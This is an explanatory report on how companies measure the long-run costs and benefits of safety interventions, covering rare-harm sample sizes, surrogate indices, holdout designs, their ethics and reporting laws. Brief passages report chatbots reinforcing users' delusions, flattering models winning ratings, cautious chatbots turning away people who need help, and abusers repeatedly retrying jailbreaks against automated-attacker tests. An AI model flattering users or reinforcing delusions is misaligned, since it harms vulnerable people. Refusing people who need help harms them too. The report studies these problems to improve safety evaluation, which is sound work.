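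A live experiment with real users can capture these changes, but it needs enough cases to compare. Suppose a company wants to know whether a safety intervention halves a harm. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the reduction if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of users needed in each group is:

*n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²*

Here p is the share of users harmed without the intervention and q is the share harmed with it. The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates as (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. If the harm is rare and q is half of p, the formula simplifies to about 47 ÷ p. The company therefore needs enough users to produce about 47 cases in the group without the intervention, however rare the harm is.

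| Share of users harmed | Users per group to detect a halving | Users per group to detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 67,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 149 million |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 1.5 billion |

The first rate, about 0.07%, is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI could easily run an experiment with 67,000 people in each group.

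But many of these people would have shown the same signs without a chatbot. Suppose ChatGPT causes or worsens a tenth of the cases, and a change to the model prevents half of those. The overall rate falls by only 5%, and the company needs about 8.7 million people per group to detect the drop, instead of 67,000.

Detection errors make rare harms even harder to measure. If a harm affects one user in a million, and the software that looks for it wrongly flags one in 10,000, a million users will produce about 101 flags, of which only one is a real case. Halving the harm would reduce the flags to 100.5 on average. People would have to check the flagged cases by hand, and for some harms they couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether the harm had occurred.

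Warning signs are much easier to track. In real use, GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in about 5 of every 100,000 replies. By the same formula, a company could detect a halving of that rate with about 900,000 replies from each version, if the replies were independent. The company would need more because replies aren't quite independent, as one person in crisis may account for dozens, but it would still have enough data within days.

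A company usually can't do the same for the gravest outcomes. A death or violent crime happens outside the chat, perhaps months later, and the company may never hear about it, especially if the victim never used the product. If a model might contribute to a disaster once in several years, an experiment of any size would probably have no cases in either group.

Simulation can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Testers need hard prompts to find such failures. These prompts don't measure how often a model will help with an attack, but they can reveal that it is able to help and won't always refuse, which is enough reason to delay a release.

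### Abusers who adapt

The benefit of a safety intervention can also shrink after release, because people who want to misuse a model have reason to work around its refusals, and they learn from each other. A test that uses a fixed set of attacks measures how well the model resists methods people have already tried, so it tends to overstate the protection against people who can change their approach.

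The same safety improvement can reduce the risk from a casual abuser far more than the risk from one who keeps trying. On one of OpenAI's tests with automated attackers, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, so failures per attempt fell by 94%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once against the old model and a 19% chance against the new one. After 1,000 attempts, the chances would be nearly 100% and 88%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent and a company can notice and block someone who keeps trying.

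OpenAI also tests its models against attackers that adjust their strategy over several messages, and counts the model as safe only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. This is good evidence that some of the protection carries over to new attacks. But tests with automated attackers before a release can't show what attacks people will come up with in the following year.

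A live experiment could also overstate the benefit, even if it ran for months. Suppose a company gives half its users a model that refuses more dangerous requests. Some abusers in that group will open new accounts, and about half of those accounts will get the old model. Misuse then falls in one group and rises in the other, so the difference between them is larger than the misuse the change prevented. After a full launch, the same people might move to a competitor's model, much as people who saw fewer toxic posts on Facebook spent more time on other sites. The company's records would then show a reduction in harm that victims did not experience.

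Some abusers give up when misuse gets harder, and developers can respond to new attacks. OpenAI checks each new model against attacks found in earlier rounds and keeps training new automated attackers. This work can keep the benefit from fading, but the cost continues as long as the model is in use.

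## Predicting long-run effects from short-run signals

Companies that run thousands of experiments a year can't keep each one going for months, because the tests would compete for users and teams would wait too long to learn whether their work had helped. They would like to predict long-run effects from two-week tests instead. If such predictions were reliable, a developer could learn the lasting cost of a safety intervention without running a long experiment.

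### The surrogate index

The idea comes from medicine. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug helps people live longer, so researchers often use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once we know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment a patient received must not help us predict the outcome. If two patients have equally small tumours but the one who took the drug is more likely to die because of its side effects, tumour size fails the condition.

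Few single measurements pass, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction. A feed that wants to know how a change affects the number of people still using it after six months could apply their method like this:

1. Take past data on people whose six-month outcome is already known. Fit a model that predicts this outcome from proxies measured in the first two weeks, such as clicks and visits, and from earlier characteristics, such as age.
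2. Run the new experiment for two weeks and measure the same proxies in both groups.
3. Use the model to predict the six-month outcome of everyone in the experiment.
4. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

As a formula, with s for a person's proxies and x for their characteristics:

*index(s, x) = average long-run outcome, in the past data, of people with proxies s and characteristics x*

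*estimated long-run effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the control group*

If the model is linear, the predicted long-run effect is the sum of the effects on the proxies, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose each extra visit is associated with a 2 percentage point higher chance of staying, and each extra click with a 0.1 percentage point higher chance. A change that adds 0.1 visits and removes one click per person is then predicted to raise the chance of staying by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 percentage points.

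The past data don't have to come from an experiment, which makes the method cheap. But the prediction is reliable only under three conditions, in addition to random assignment in the new test:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Nothing that the company failed to record affects both the proxies and the long-run outcome.
- **Full mediation.** The change affects the long-run outcome only through the proxies.
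- **Comparability.** People with the same proxies and characteristics have the same expected outcome in the past data and in the new experiment.

The first two conditions are part of Prentice's condition, as Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. A company can't check the conditions with the data it uses for the index, because the past data don't include the new treatment and the new experiment doesn't include the long-run outcome.

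Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training programme for welfare recipients, with nine years of results. They set aside the long-run outcomes for one site, Riverside, and built the index from three other sites. Using only the first six quarters of data on work, earnings and welfare payments, the index predicted that the programme had raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.1 percentage points over the nine years. The measured effect was 6.4 points. Assuming that the average effect of the first six quarters would last would have given a prediction of 11.7 points.

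This result is impressive but depends heavily on the conditions. Without Prentice's condition, the same six quarters were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Comparability failed a direct test. Over the nine years, people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than similar people elsewhere with the same first six quarters. The prediction probably held anyway because an error that affects both groups equally cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

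### How an index can reject a good clickbait filter

Sometimes a surrogate gives the wrong sign for the long-run effect, which researchers call the surrogate paradox. In this invented example, a feed's past data show that people who click 1% more are 0.1% more likely to be using the feed six months later. A new filter demotes clickbait and reduces clicks by 5%, so an index based on clicks predicts a loss of 0.5% of users. The filter actually produces a gain of 0.3%, because all three conditions fail:

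| What the estimate takes into account | Condition that had failed | Estimated effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks go with staying in the past data | | −0.5% |
| People with more free time click more and also stay longer, so 1% more clicks causes only a 0.04% rise in staying | No unmeasured confounding | −0.2% |
| The lost clicks were on misleading headlines, which gave nobody a reason to stay | Comparability | 0 |
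| People learn to trust the feed, and trust isn't among the proxies | Full mediation | +0.3% |

An average can also mislead when an effect differs between people. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a streaming service that increases viewing among subscribers who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduces it among those who might leave. For example, 800 loyal subscribers might watch two more hours a month while 200 who are considering leaving watch one hour less. Average viewing would rise by 1.4 hours, but if each lost hour makes a subscriber in the second group 5 percentage points more likely to cancel, the service would still lose ten customers.

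More proxies can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on adverts, using past data on informative adverts. The index would greatly overestimate purchases from a clickbait advert, because people click on it without wanting the product. Adding time spent on the seller's site would reduce the error, since people who feel misled leave quickly. The feed could record how long people stay on an article after clicking, so that a lost click on a bad article would count for less.

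Trust is harder to include because little of it has formed after two weeks. A clickbait filter also stays on after the test, so even a perfect measure of trust on day 14 would miss the trust that people gain from day 15 onwards. A permanent change therefore violates the full-mediation condition almost by definition. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a version of the index that accounts for continued treatment. This version did better than existing methods on two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, each with more than a million users.

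The same errors can favour an unsafe chatbot. If users who give more thumbs-up ratings have tended to stay, an index built on ratings will predict that a flattering model, which attracts such ratings, will retain users. That prediction could be wrong if past users gave those ratings because the model solved their problems.

### Comparisons with real long-run results

Netflix's 95% agreement between two-week and two-month decisions, mentioned earlier, comes from the largest public test of the method. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They predicted each metric's 63-day average from its daily values in the first 14 days, then checked whether the prediction and the full result were both significantly positive, both significantly negative or both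 insignificant.

Much of this agreement was easy to achieve. About 79% of the 63-day results were insignificant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. The published figures are slightly inconsistent as well. The two-week predictions were insignificant in 86.5% of cases, which implies that at least 7.5% of the decisions differed.

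The results for successful changes are more informative. Of the versions that qualified for launch under the index, 79% were also significantly positive after 63 days. The index identified only 65% of the versions that qualified under the longer test, but none of the versions it selected turned out significantly negative.

Zhang and colleagues argue that relying on short tests is still worthwhile, because Netflix could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month ones and would need only about 53% more tests to make up for the missed successes. This is a good argument for product improvements, where one gain can replace another, but it is weaker for safety, since a better film recommendation doesn't make up for a wrongly rejected safeguard.

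In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) studied which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount to keep them from cancelling. In an August 2018 experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, the newspaper cut the price for a random group from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers predicted long-run revenue from six months of payments and reading, and used the predictions to choose whom to target. They compared this choice with one based on 18 months of actual revenue.

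The two targeting rules performed about equally well, and the researchers ruled out a large loss from using predictions. The index also did better than targeting on short-run proxies alone. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Yang and colleagues explain why a biased index can still lead to good decisions. To decide whether to offer someone a discount, the newspaper only needs to know whether the discount raises revenue, so an index that predicts a gain of $20 when the true gain is $5 still leads to the right choice. For a clickbait filter, though, even the sign of the effect is uncertain.

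The method also suited the discount better than it would suit a permanent safety change. The discount ended after eight weeks, and for months afterwards the researchers kept recording what people read and paid, so the proxies included much of the reaction to the discount.

### When past behaviour misleads

Pandora's long experiment with audio ads shows how badly ordinary behavioural data can mislead. Goli and colleagues took 18 million listeners who had received the normal ad settings and tried to estimate the effect of ads without using the experiment. They then compared the answers with the experimental result:

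| Method | Estimated change in listening per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and past behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on how much advertisers wanted each age group in each region | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods did worse. Following the same listeners over 20 months overstated the effect of ad load on listening by a factor of about three. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and then hears fewer per hour, so long listening is a cause of low ad load as well as a result of it.

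The observational methods even estimated that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, when more ads increased them.

The researchers were estimating the effect of ads, not testing a surrogate index, which would predict later behaviour from early behaviour. But an index built on past behaviour faces the same difficulty, because it has to separate the effects of clicks or visits from everything else that distinguishes people who click and visit a lot.

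A biased index can still be useful for decisions. At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, participants from two organisations with observational indices said that the effects their indices predicted were highly correlated with long-run effects in their A/B tests. Participants also warned that these indices often have misleadingly narrow confidence intervals, because the intervals reflect chance variation among users but not the possibility that a correlation in the model isn't causal.

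### Learning from past experiments

Comparing heavy and light users can mislead a company about how a short-run proxy such as clicks affects long-run use, because the two groups may also differ in free time and enthusiasm. A company with many finished experiments can partly avoid this problem, since random assignment changed the proxy for reasons unrelated to those traits. If past changes that raised clicks by 1% also raised six-month use by 0.04%, the company has better evidence of what clicks cause than the user comparison would give it.

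Plotting each experiment's long-run effect against its short-run effect and fitting a line, the obvious way to predict one from the other, gives misleading results when the true effects are small. By chance, the treated group in some experiments will be slightly more enthusiastic than the control group, and will both click more and stay longer. In other experiments the imbalance will be reversed. The plotted points will therefore slope upwards even if none of the changes did anything. A company can check this by reshuffling users into fake treatment and control groups and plotting the results.

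Statisticians call this correlated measurement error. With one proxy, a line fitted to many experiments of equal size has roughly this slope:

*fitted slope = w × causal slope + (1 − w) × slope among individual users*

Here w is the share of the variation in measured short-run effects that comes from real differences between the changes rather than chance. In the clickbait example, the causal slope is 0.04 and the slope among users is 0.1. If w is 25%, the fitted slope is 0.085, so the company has removed only a quarter of the confounding. Running more experiments of the same size wouldn't help. With ten times as many users in each experiment, w would rise to 77% and the fitted slope would fall to about 0.054.

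Splitting each experiment removes the bias more cheaply. The company randomly divides the users in each experiment into two halves, A and B, both of which contain treated and control users. It then calculates:

*slope = sum of (short-run effect in A × long-run effect in B) ÷ sum of (short-run effect in A × short-run effect in B)*

The sums run over all past experiments. If half A has, by chance, too many enthusiastic people in its treated group, that imbalance is unrelated to any in half B, so the chance errors average out. Any real effect of the change appears in both halves. Bibaut and colleagues show that a method of this kind approaches the right answer as the number of experiments grows, even if each one is small, as long as the experiments together contain enough real variation.

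For the clickbait filter, a perfect version of this method would correct the predicted loss from 0.5% to 0.2%. It would still get the sign wrong, because it only removes the confounding. The filter would still remove a different kind of click than past changes did, and the proxies would still leave out trust. Bibaut and colleagues extend their method to effects that bypass the main proxies, but those effects must still show up in something measured early. A survey question about trust might work, if past experiments that affected trust had included the same question.

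Hartog and colleagues took a different approach in October 2026, using the 196 DoorDash experiments mentioned earlier. Their method predicts a new experiment's later effect from experiments whose effects developed similarly in the early days. It works with daily differences between the treated and control groups, so the company doesn't have to store data on individuals.

The DoorDash data gave two reasons to doubt a standard index. The relationship between early and late treatment effects differed clearly from the relationship between early and late levels of the metrics. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 statistical tests, experiments with similar early effects followed a different pattern from the rest, so a single formula would fit many of them poorly.

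To test the method, the researchers used effects on days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. They trained it on the oldest 50 to 140 experiments and predicted the next 50, as a company would have to do in practice. It had lower errors than two methods that predicted outcomes for the treated and control groups and took the difference. The researchers couldn't compare it with a full surrogate index because that requires data on individuals.

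Matching experiments by their early effects is promising for safety changes because it would compare a loss that shrinks every day with other shrinking losses. But the pool must include experiments that ran long enough for such losses to become gains, and 55 days may be too short. The theory behind the method also assumes that each experiment is large enough to make chance differences between users negligible. An experiment on a clickbait filter that changes daily use by a few tenths of a percent could easily violate that assumption.

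### What platforms use

Experts at the workshop generally preferred simple surrogates. They broadly agreed that it is often hard to improve on an autosurrogate, which uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to predict the long-run effect on the same metric. If daily use typically rises twice as much in the long run as in the first two weeks, a two-week gain of 0.2% becomes a predicted long-run gain of 0.4%. Managers can understand this calculation, but they tend to lose trust in a complicated index when nobody can explain why it moved.

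Sigerson and colleagues note that participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is a lower standard than predicting the size of that result. The experts also named cases where an autosurrogate may do badly. Monthly active users has no obvious equivalent in a two-week test, and few people book a holiday in any given fortnight. Radical changes and new products are also difficult cases.

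A clickbait filter belongs on that list. The filter in the earlier example began with a loss of 0.5% and ended with a gain of 0.3%. Its effect on day 14 was −0.28%, so multiplying that effect by any positive conversion factor would wrongly predict a long-run loss.

The experts also generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the kind of change it was built on. A surrogate that predicts the effects of notifications could be very misleading for a change to ranking. A surrogate can also stop working if a team starts trying to raise it directly. Suppose people who return on day 7 usually remain active on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a weekly notification, without giving anyone a better reason to stay. One participant was more optimistic that broadly defined measures could work across different kinds of change.

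Both views make sense if what matters is how a change affects people. Changes made by different teams can share a surrogate if they work through the same mechanism. A clickbait filter and a filter for irrelevant notifications both prevent wasted attention, so a long test of one could help predict the effects of the other. A filter for hateful posts that some readers enjoy probably works through a different mechanism.

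The workshop's firmest conclusion was that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Even one or a few can reveal a serious error. Learning a surrogate entirely from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has proxies, and usually many more for a precise result. Many companies don't have enough relevant experiments.

### Predictions for safety changes

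The shortage of long experiments is worse for safety interventions, and an index's high overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a company checks its short-run index against 100 long experiments, of which 95 tested ordinary product changes and five tested changes to content quality. The index correctly predicts the sign of the long-run effect for 94 of the ordinary changes and one of the quality changes. It is right 95% of the time overall but wrong on four of the five quality changes, which matter most to a safety team.

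The company should therefore report the index's accuracy on safety changes separately, even if the sample is too small for a firm estimate. Until there are enough cases, a predicted loss from a clickbait filter is a better reason to extend the test than to cancel it. Sigerson and colleagues say decision-makers can appropriately adjust a prediction when they know how a new experiment differs from past ones. A safety team could reasonably argue that a filter's benefits will take months to appear. But it should say beforehand what early signs it expects, such as fewer people leaving an article within seconds, because otherwise it could use the same argument to defend any change that loses users.

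For chatbots, a company would have to build most of this evidence from scratch. A surrogate from a social feed is unlikely to predict how people respond to fewer refusals or less flattery, because those changes work through different mechanisms. Even an excellent prediction of retention would leave out the harm that a change prevents, which the company could predict only from past data on such harm.

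## Holdouts and long experiments for safety interventions

Some companies run the long experiments needed to check such predictions. Sigerson and colleagues found that at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. Their public examples come from Google Search, Facebook, Pinterest and Airbnb, and none is a test of a chatbot.

Such an experiment has to leave some people without the change, at least for a while. What it can show depends on what those people go without, and for how long:

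| Design | Who the company compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-change holdout | People without one filter, and everyone else | What does this filter do after a year? |
| Cumulative holdout | People without any of the year's changes, and everyone else | Did the year's work as a whole help? |
| Safety-only holdout | People without the safety filters but with every other change, and everyone else | What do the filters cost or bring in together? |
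| Staggered start | Random groups that get the filter in different months | How does the effect grow with time? |
| Common final period | Two groups with different pasts and the same version now | Did the earlier experience change people's habits? |
| Group randomisation | Whole friend groups, regions or countries | What happens when the people around you have the filter too? |

### One filter, all the filters, or a year's work

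A single-change holdout is the easiest to interpret, but it takes a lot of upkeep. *SQR* (2018), a guide to rolling out new features in stages, warns that companies end most long holdouts without having learned anything. It recommends a long holdout only for a clear purpose, for example when people's response to the feature will probably change over time, or when an early gain is so large that it will go into financial forecasts. A clickbait filter qualifies because the main business argument for it is that trust builds up slowly.

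The design fails when filters overlap. Suppose two filters catch mostly the same misleading headlines. If the company withholds either one, the other still catches most of those headlines, so two separate holdouts will each find almost no effect. If the company acted on both results, it would delete both filters, and users would again see all the headlines the filters had caught.

A safety-only holdout avoids this mistake by removing the filters together. Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout" was roughly of this kind, and the people in it ended up less active. This design doesn't show which filter matters, but a company can find out by adding groups. With two filters, it needs four groups: one with both, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. Ten filters would need 1,024 groups, so in practice the company has to choose a few combinations.

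A cumulative holdout, which teams often use to track their progress, is a poor way to measure an alignment tax because it shows only the combined effect of all changes. If growth changes raise daily use by 2% over the year and safety changes lower it by 0.5%, the holdout shows a gain of 1.5%. It would show the same gain if growth changes had raised daily use by 1% and safety changes had raised it by 0.5%.

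The old version shown to a holdout group also gets worse over time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of policy proposals for recommender systems, points out that if a company stops retraining the models that predict relevance for the holdout group, that group's feed becomes artificially poor. This makes the year's changes look better than they were. A safety-only holdout is less exposed to this problem because its members still get all non-safety updates.

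### Staggered starts and a common final period

With a staggered start, everyone eventually gets the filter. Suppose a platform randomly splits its users into four equal groups and gives them the filter in January, April, July and October. In September the January group has had the filter for eight months and the October group hasn't had it at all, so comparing them shows the eight-month effect. Seasons and other product updates affect both groups alike.

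From October, every user has the filter, so the company can still compare longer with shorter exposure but can no longer measure the total effect. If the effect takes more than a year to settle, as the effect on listening did on Pandora, this schedule ends too early. Changes caused by the date can also be mistaken for effects of longer exposure. A filter against political clickbait might do little in a quiet spring and a lot before a November election, regardless of how long users have had it.

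Hohnhold and colleagues measured learned effects in ads by giving both groups the same treatment in a final period, and this method also works for safety changes. Suppose that after six months, people with a clickbait filter make 0.1% more visits than people without it. The company then gives both groups the filter, and the first group makes 0.4% more visits than the second. Because both groups now have the filter, the 0.4% must be a learned gain from the previous six months. The filter's immediate effect was therefore a 0.3% loss in visits.

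The second group starts learning as soon as it gets the filter, so the company has to measure quickly. If half of the remaining gap between the groups closes every 30 days, an average over the first two weeks will understate the learned effect by about 15%. For a safety change, it makes sense to give both groups the safer version during the measurement, which also stops withholding it from the second group.

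### When the comparison group benefits too

A test that assigns individuals to groups can miss most of the benefit of a safety change, because the change also protects people who don't have it. Suppose everyone on a social app gets ten abusive replies a month. The company adds a prompt asking people to reconsider before posting abuse, and those who see it send half as many abusive replies. In a test, a random half of users see the prompt.

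Users in each group reply to both groups equally, so everyone now gets 7.5 abusive replies instead of 10. The test therefore shows no difference between the groups in the abuse they receive. The company might drop a feature that has already reduced abuse by a quarter and would reduce it by half after a full launch.

Hiding abuse from readers causes a milder version of the same problem. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from people, the posts those people wrote themselves became less toxic, and their friends in any comparison group would have seen the improvement.

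The remedy is to randomise whole communities. Suppose 80% of the replies people get come from their own region, and the company introduces the prompt in a random half of regions. People in those regions get 5.5 abusive replies a month and people elsewhere get 9.5. The difference of 4 is 80% of the true effect, which is 5. The company could also randomise groups of friends, but many friendships cross the boundaries between groups. Countries have fewer links between them, but there are few of them and they differ a lot, so one election or price rise could easily hide the effect of a filter.

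Companies have mostly not measured spillovers in their long tests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the long comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects only on the people reading the feeds, not on their friends or the people who write posts. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), a review, argues that we can't readily infer effects on society from effects on individuals, and that this could be why observational studies often find harm from social media while many randomised trials don't. This possible explanation isn't evidence that the harm is real.

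The responses of creators and attackers are harder to measure, because they respond to a change only once it affects enough of their audience. If publishers write plainer headlines after a full launch, people in the holdout see those headlines too, so the filter has little left to demote and the two groups hardly differ. Even a well-run holdout can then lead the company to conclude that the filter is useless and remove it, and publishers would have a reason to write clickbait again.

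To guard against this, the company should count how many misleading headlines publishers produce before and after the launch, as well as how many of them people see. It could also launch in one language first, since most publishers write in only one. Spammers who work in many languages could still move to other languages, so the test might overstate how much spam a worldwide launch would prevent.

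### How many people a long test needs

For an average such as daily activity, a common rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n = 16 × σ² ÷ δ²*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across people, and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The factor of 16 is based on the same error rates as the earlier formula for rare harms.

Suppose people use an app on half of all days on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A relative change of 0.1% is a difference of 0.0005, so to detect it the company needs 16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0005², or about ten million people in each group. Because the difference is squared, detecting a 1% change takes only about 100,000 people per group.

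Running the test for longer doesn't make up for having too few people, because most of the variation is between heavy and light users and doesn't average out over time. Adjusting for how active each person was before the test helps much more. If earlier activity has a correlation of 0.8 with later activity, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and the ten million people needed fall to 3.7 million. The adjustment helps less as the test goes on and people's habits change, and it doesn't help at all with new users.

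A holdout can also be about half as large if the rest of the platform serves as the comparison group, because nearly all of the chance error then comes from the smaller group. Detecting the 0.1% change would then take a holdout of about five million people. A very large platform could hold out that many people and still have most of its users in the comparison group, but a company with eight million users couldn't.

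Randomising regions costs a great deal of precision, since people in one region resemble each other and go through the same events:

*equivalent number of independent people = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]*

Here m is the number of people per region and ρ is the correlation between two people in the same region. With 10,000 people per region and a correlation of only 0.01, a test on ten million people is about as precise as one that randomizes 100,000 people individually. The smallest detectable change rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Companies must choose between a precise estimate that leaves out spillovers and a rough one that includes most of them. For a change meant to reduce abuse between users, the rough estimate is usually more useful. Abuse might fall by a quarter, which is large enough to detect, even if the effect on daily activity is a fraction of a percent and too small to measure.

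The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that if a platform's main measures typically move by a few percentage points a year, its holdout should be able to detect a one-point change. In the example above, that requires only about 26,000 people per group. This standard is reasonable for measuring a year's work as a whole, but far too coarse for a quality filter that changes daily activity by a few tenths of a percent.

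Effects on attitudes also tend to be small. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, an account of the re-ranking experiment by Stray and colleagues, reports an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations. A company needs about 18,000 completed surveys in each group to detect an effect of that size.

### Faults that build up over a year

Long experiments also have problems that short ones mostly don't. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that these problems can affect a result more than the change the company is testing.

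One problem with long tests is that companies often refine the new design while the test is running, as Sigerson and colleagues note. The final result then reflects a series of versions, most of which the company no longer uses. Freezing the design solves this but makes the result out of date. A practical compromise is to keep the long test going, record every revision, and run a short test of each one.

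Dropout causes errors when the company looks only at people who are still active. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people. After a year, 900 remain in the comparison group and use the app on 15 days a month, while 800 remain in the treated group and use it on 16. Among those who remain, the treated group looks 7% more active. If people who left are counted as using it on zero days, the treated group averages 12.8 days and the comparison group 13.5, so the change lowered activity by 5%.

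Absent people can be counted as zero when the outcome is visits, which the company can observe, but not when it is a survey answer, because someone who doesn't answer could be happy or miserable. In *More of the Same?*, an experiment on news recommendations by Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, 34 of 200 paid participants dropped out during a 48-hour gap. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) suggests starting with a phase that is the same for everyone and gives people a reason to stay, so that those likely to quit do so before the groups are treated differently.

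People with several accounts can end up in both groups, which reduces the difference between them. If people spend a fifth of their time on a second account, and that account has an even chance of being in the other group, the difference in what the two groups experience shrinks by a fifth. Websites that recognise people by a browser cookie have a similar problem when people delete it. Assigning people to groups by their login, and linking their accounts where privacy rules allow, removes some of the error.

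The groups can also influence each other through the recommender. If it trains on clicks from both, it may learn from people with a clickbait filter which honest articles are worth reading, then recommend those articles to people without the filter. This improves the holdout's feed, so the filter looks less useful. Training separate models avoids this, but a holdout of 1% would then have a model with a hundredth of the data, and would get worse recommendations for that reason alone. The company could instead compare two equally small groups, each with a model trained only on its own data. Both models would be worse than the main one, but they would have equally little data.

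Managers may stop a test when they like or dislike the latest figures. If each week brought equally informative, independent data, checking for a significant result every week for a year would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 32%. The company should decide in advance when it will check the results and how strong the evidence must be to stop the test.

### Is it right to withhold protection?

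A safety holdout deliberately leaves some people exposed to harm the company thinks it could prevent. Most of them never learn that they are in the holdout, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. They don't choose to take part, and if the intervention works, some of them will be worse off without it.

The main argument for holdouts is that decisions based on bad evidence also hurt people. Suppose a filter protects one user in 10,000 from a serious harm each year, on a platform with 100 million users. A 1% holdout would allow about 100 of those harms a year. Wrongly dropping the filter because a short test overstated its drawbacks would allow 10,000. So the holdout prevents more harm than it allows if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than one percentage point.

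Companies also often don't know whether a change protects people. A filter can hide articles from honest publishers, and a cautious chatbot can turn away someone who needs help. Before the filter launched, everyone went without it, and few people would have called that an unethical experiment.

These arguments are convincing for clickbait, where the harm to each person is small and the benefit uncertain. They are much weaker for a safeguard against encouraging suicide. The people put at risk didn't agree to it, and the same reasoning could justify withholding almost any safeguard from a small enough group. Asking for consent would answer part of this objection, but people who volunteer to go without a safeguard probably differ from everyone else.

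The company can set a limit on harm in advance and end the test for everyone if harm in the holdout exceeds it. This works for harms common enough to count, but not for the rarest ones.

The company can also leave minors out of the holdout, but then it can't learn how the safeguard affects the people it may most need to protect. The Knight-Georgetown Institute instead recommends that holdouts include extra minors and very heavy users so that companies can measure the effects on them. A staggered start is a fairly good way to both protect minors and measure those effects. The company gives a new safeguard to a random half of minors first and to the rest a few months later, so nobody loses any protection they already had.

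A company can also compare two strengths of a safeguard, both at least as strong as the current one. If the stronger version doesn't reduce visits more than the weaker one, the company can adopt it without having left anyone unprotected during the test. But this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the safeguard against having none. If the safeguard demotes content, for example, the first 30% of demotion might produce most of the benefit or most of the harm.

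### Requiring platforms to report

A company that runs a long holdout can usually keep the results to itself. *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) argues that regulators mostly want to know what effects platforms have, and that experiments on the platforms give the most reliable answers. Currently, only employees and a few academic partners can run these experiments. A few results are public, including those from a nine-year experiment in which Meta showed some Facebook users no ads.

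The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants to make such tests compulsory. Platforms would start a new holdout each year, freeze its design for at least 12 months, and publish the results for retention, user surveys and measures of harm. An independent auditor would check that the company hadn't neglected the holdout to make its new version look better.

The *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), which Senator Sue Rezin introduced in Illinois in February, would put much of this into law. It would require 12-month holdouts, yearly public results and yearly audits. An Alabama bill included the institute's ideas on transparency and user control but left out holdouts, as the institute noted in *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions*. The Alabama bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *AL HB171* (2026).

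Minnesota already has a weaker rule. The *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), which took effect in July 2025, requires social media platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and publish how it affected people's viewing of high-quality, low-quality, unwanted or rule-breaking content (*2025 Minnesota Statutes*). A later amendment, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, keeps this clause. The clause doesn't require platforms to run long experiments or report whether people stayed or were better off.

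The stronger proposals would still produce little evidence about the cost of safety interventions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute exempts changes that aim to reduce direct and immediate harms without increasing engagement or revenue, and the Illinois bill would let the attorney general exempt them too. The exemption is humane, but the holdout group would get those changes along with everyone else, so the published results would leave out their effects. The exemption is also hard to apply, because a company needs a holdout to find out whether a filter raises engagement in the long run.

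A cumulative holdout would at least make it harder to hide a year of changes that left users worse off. But under the Illinois bill, platforms would report on their own measures of long-term value, so they could choose ones that make them look good. The bill covers systems that select or order items for people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a change in how readily a chatbot agrees with its users.

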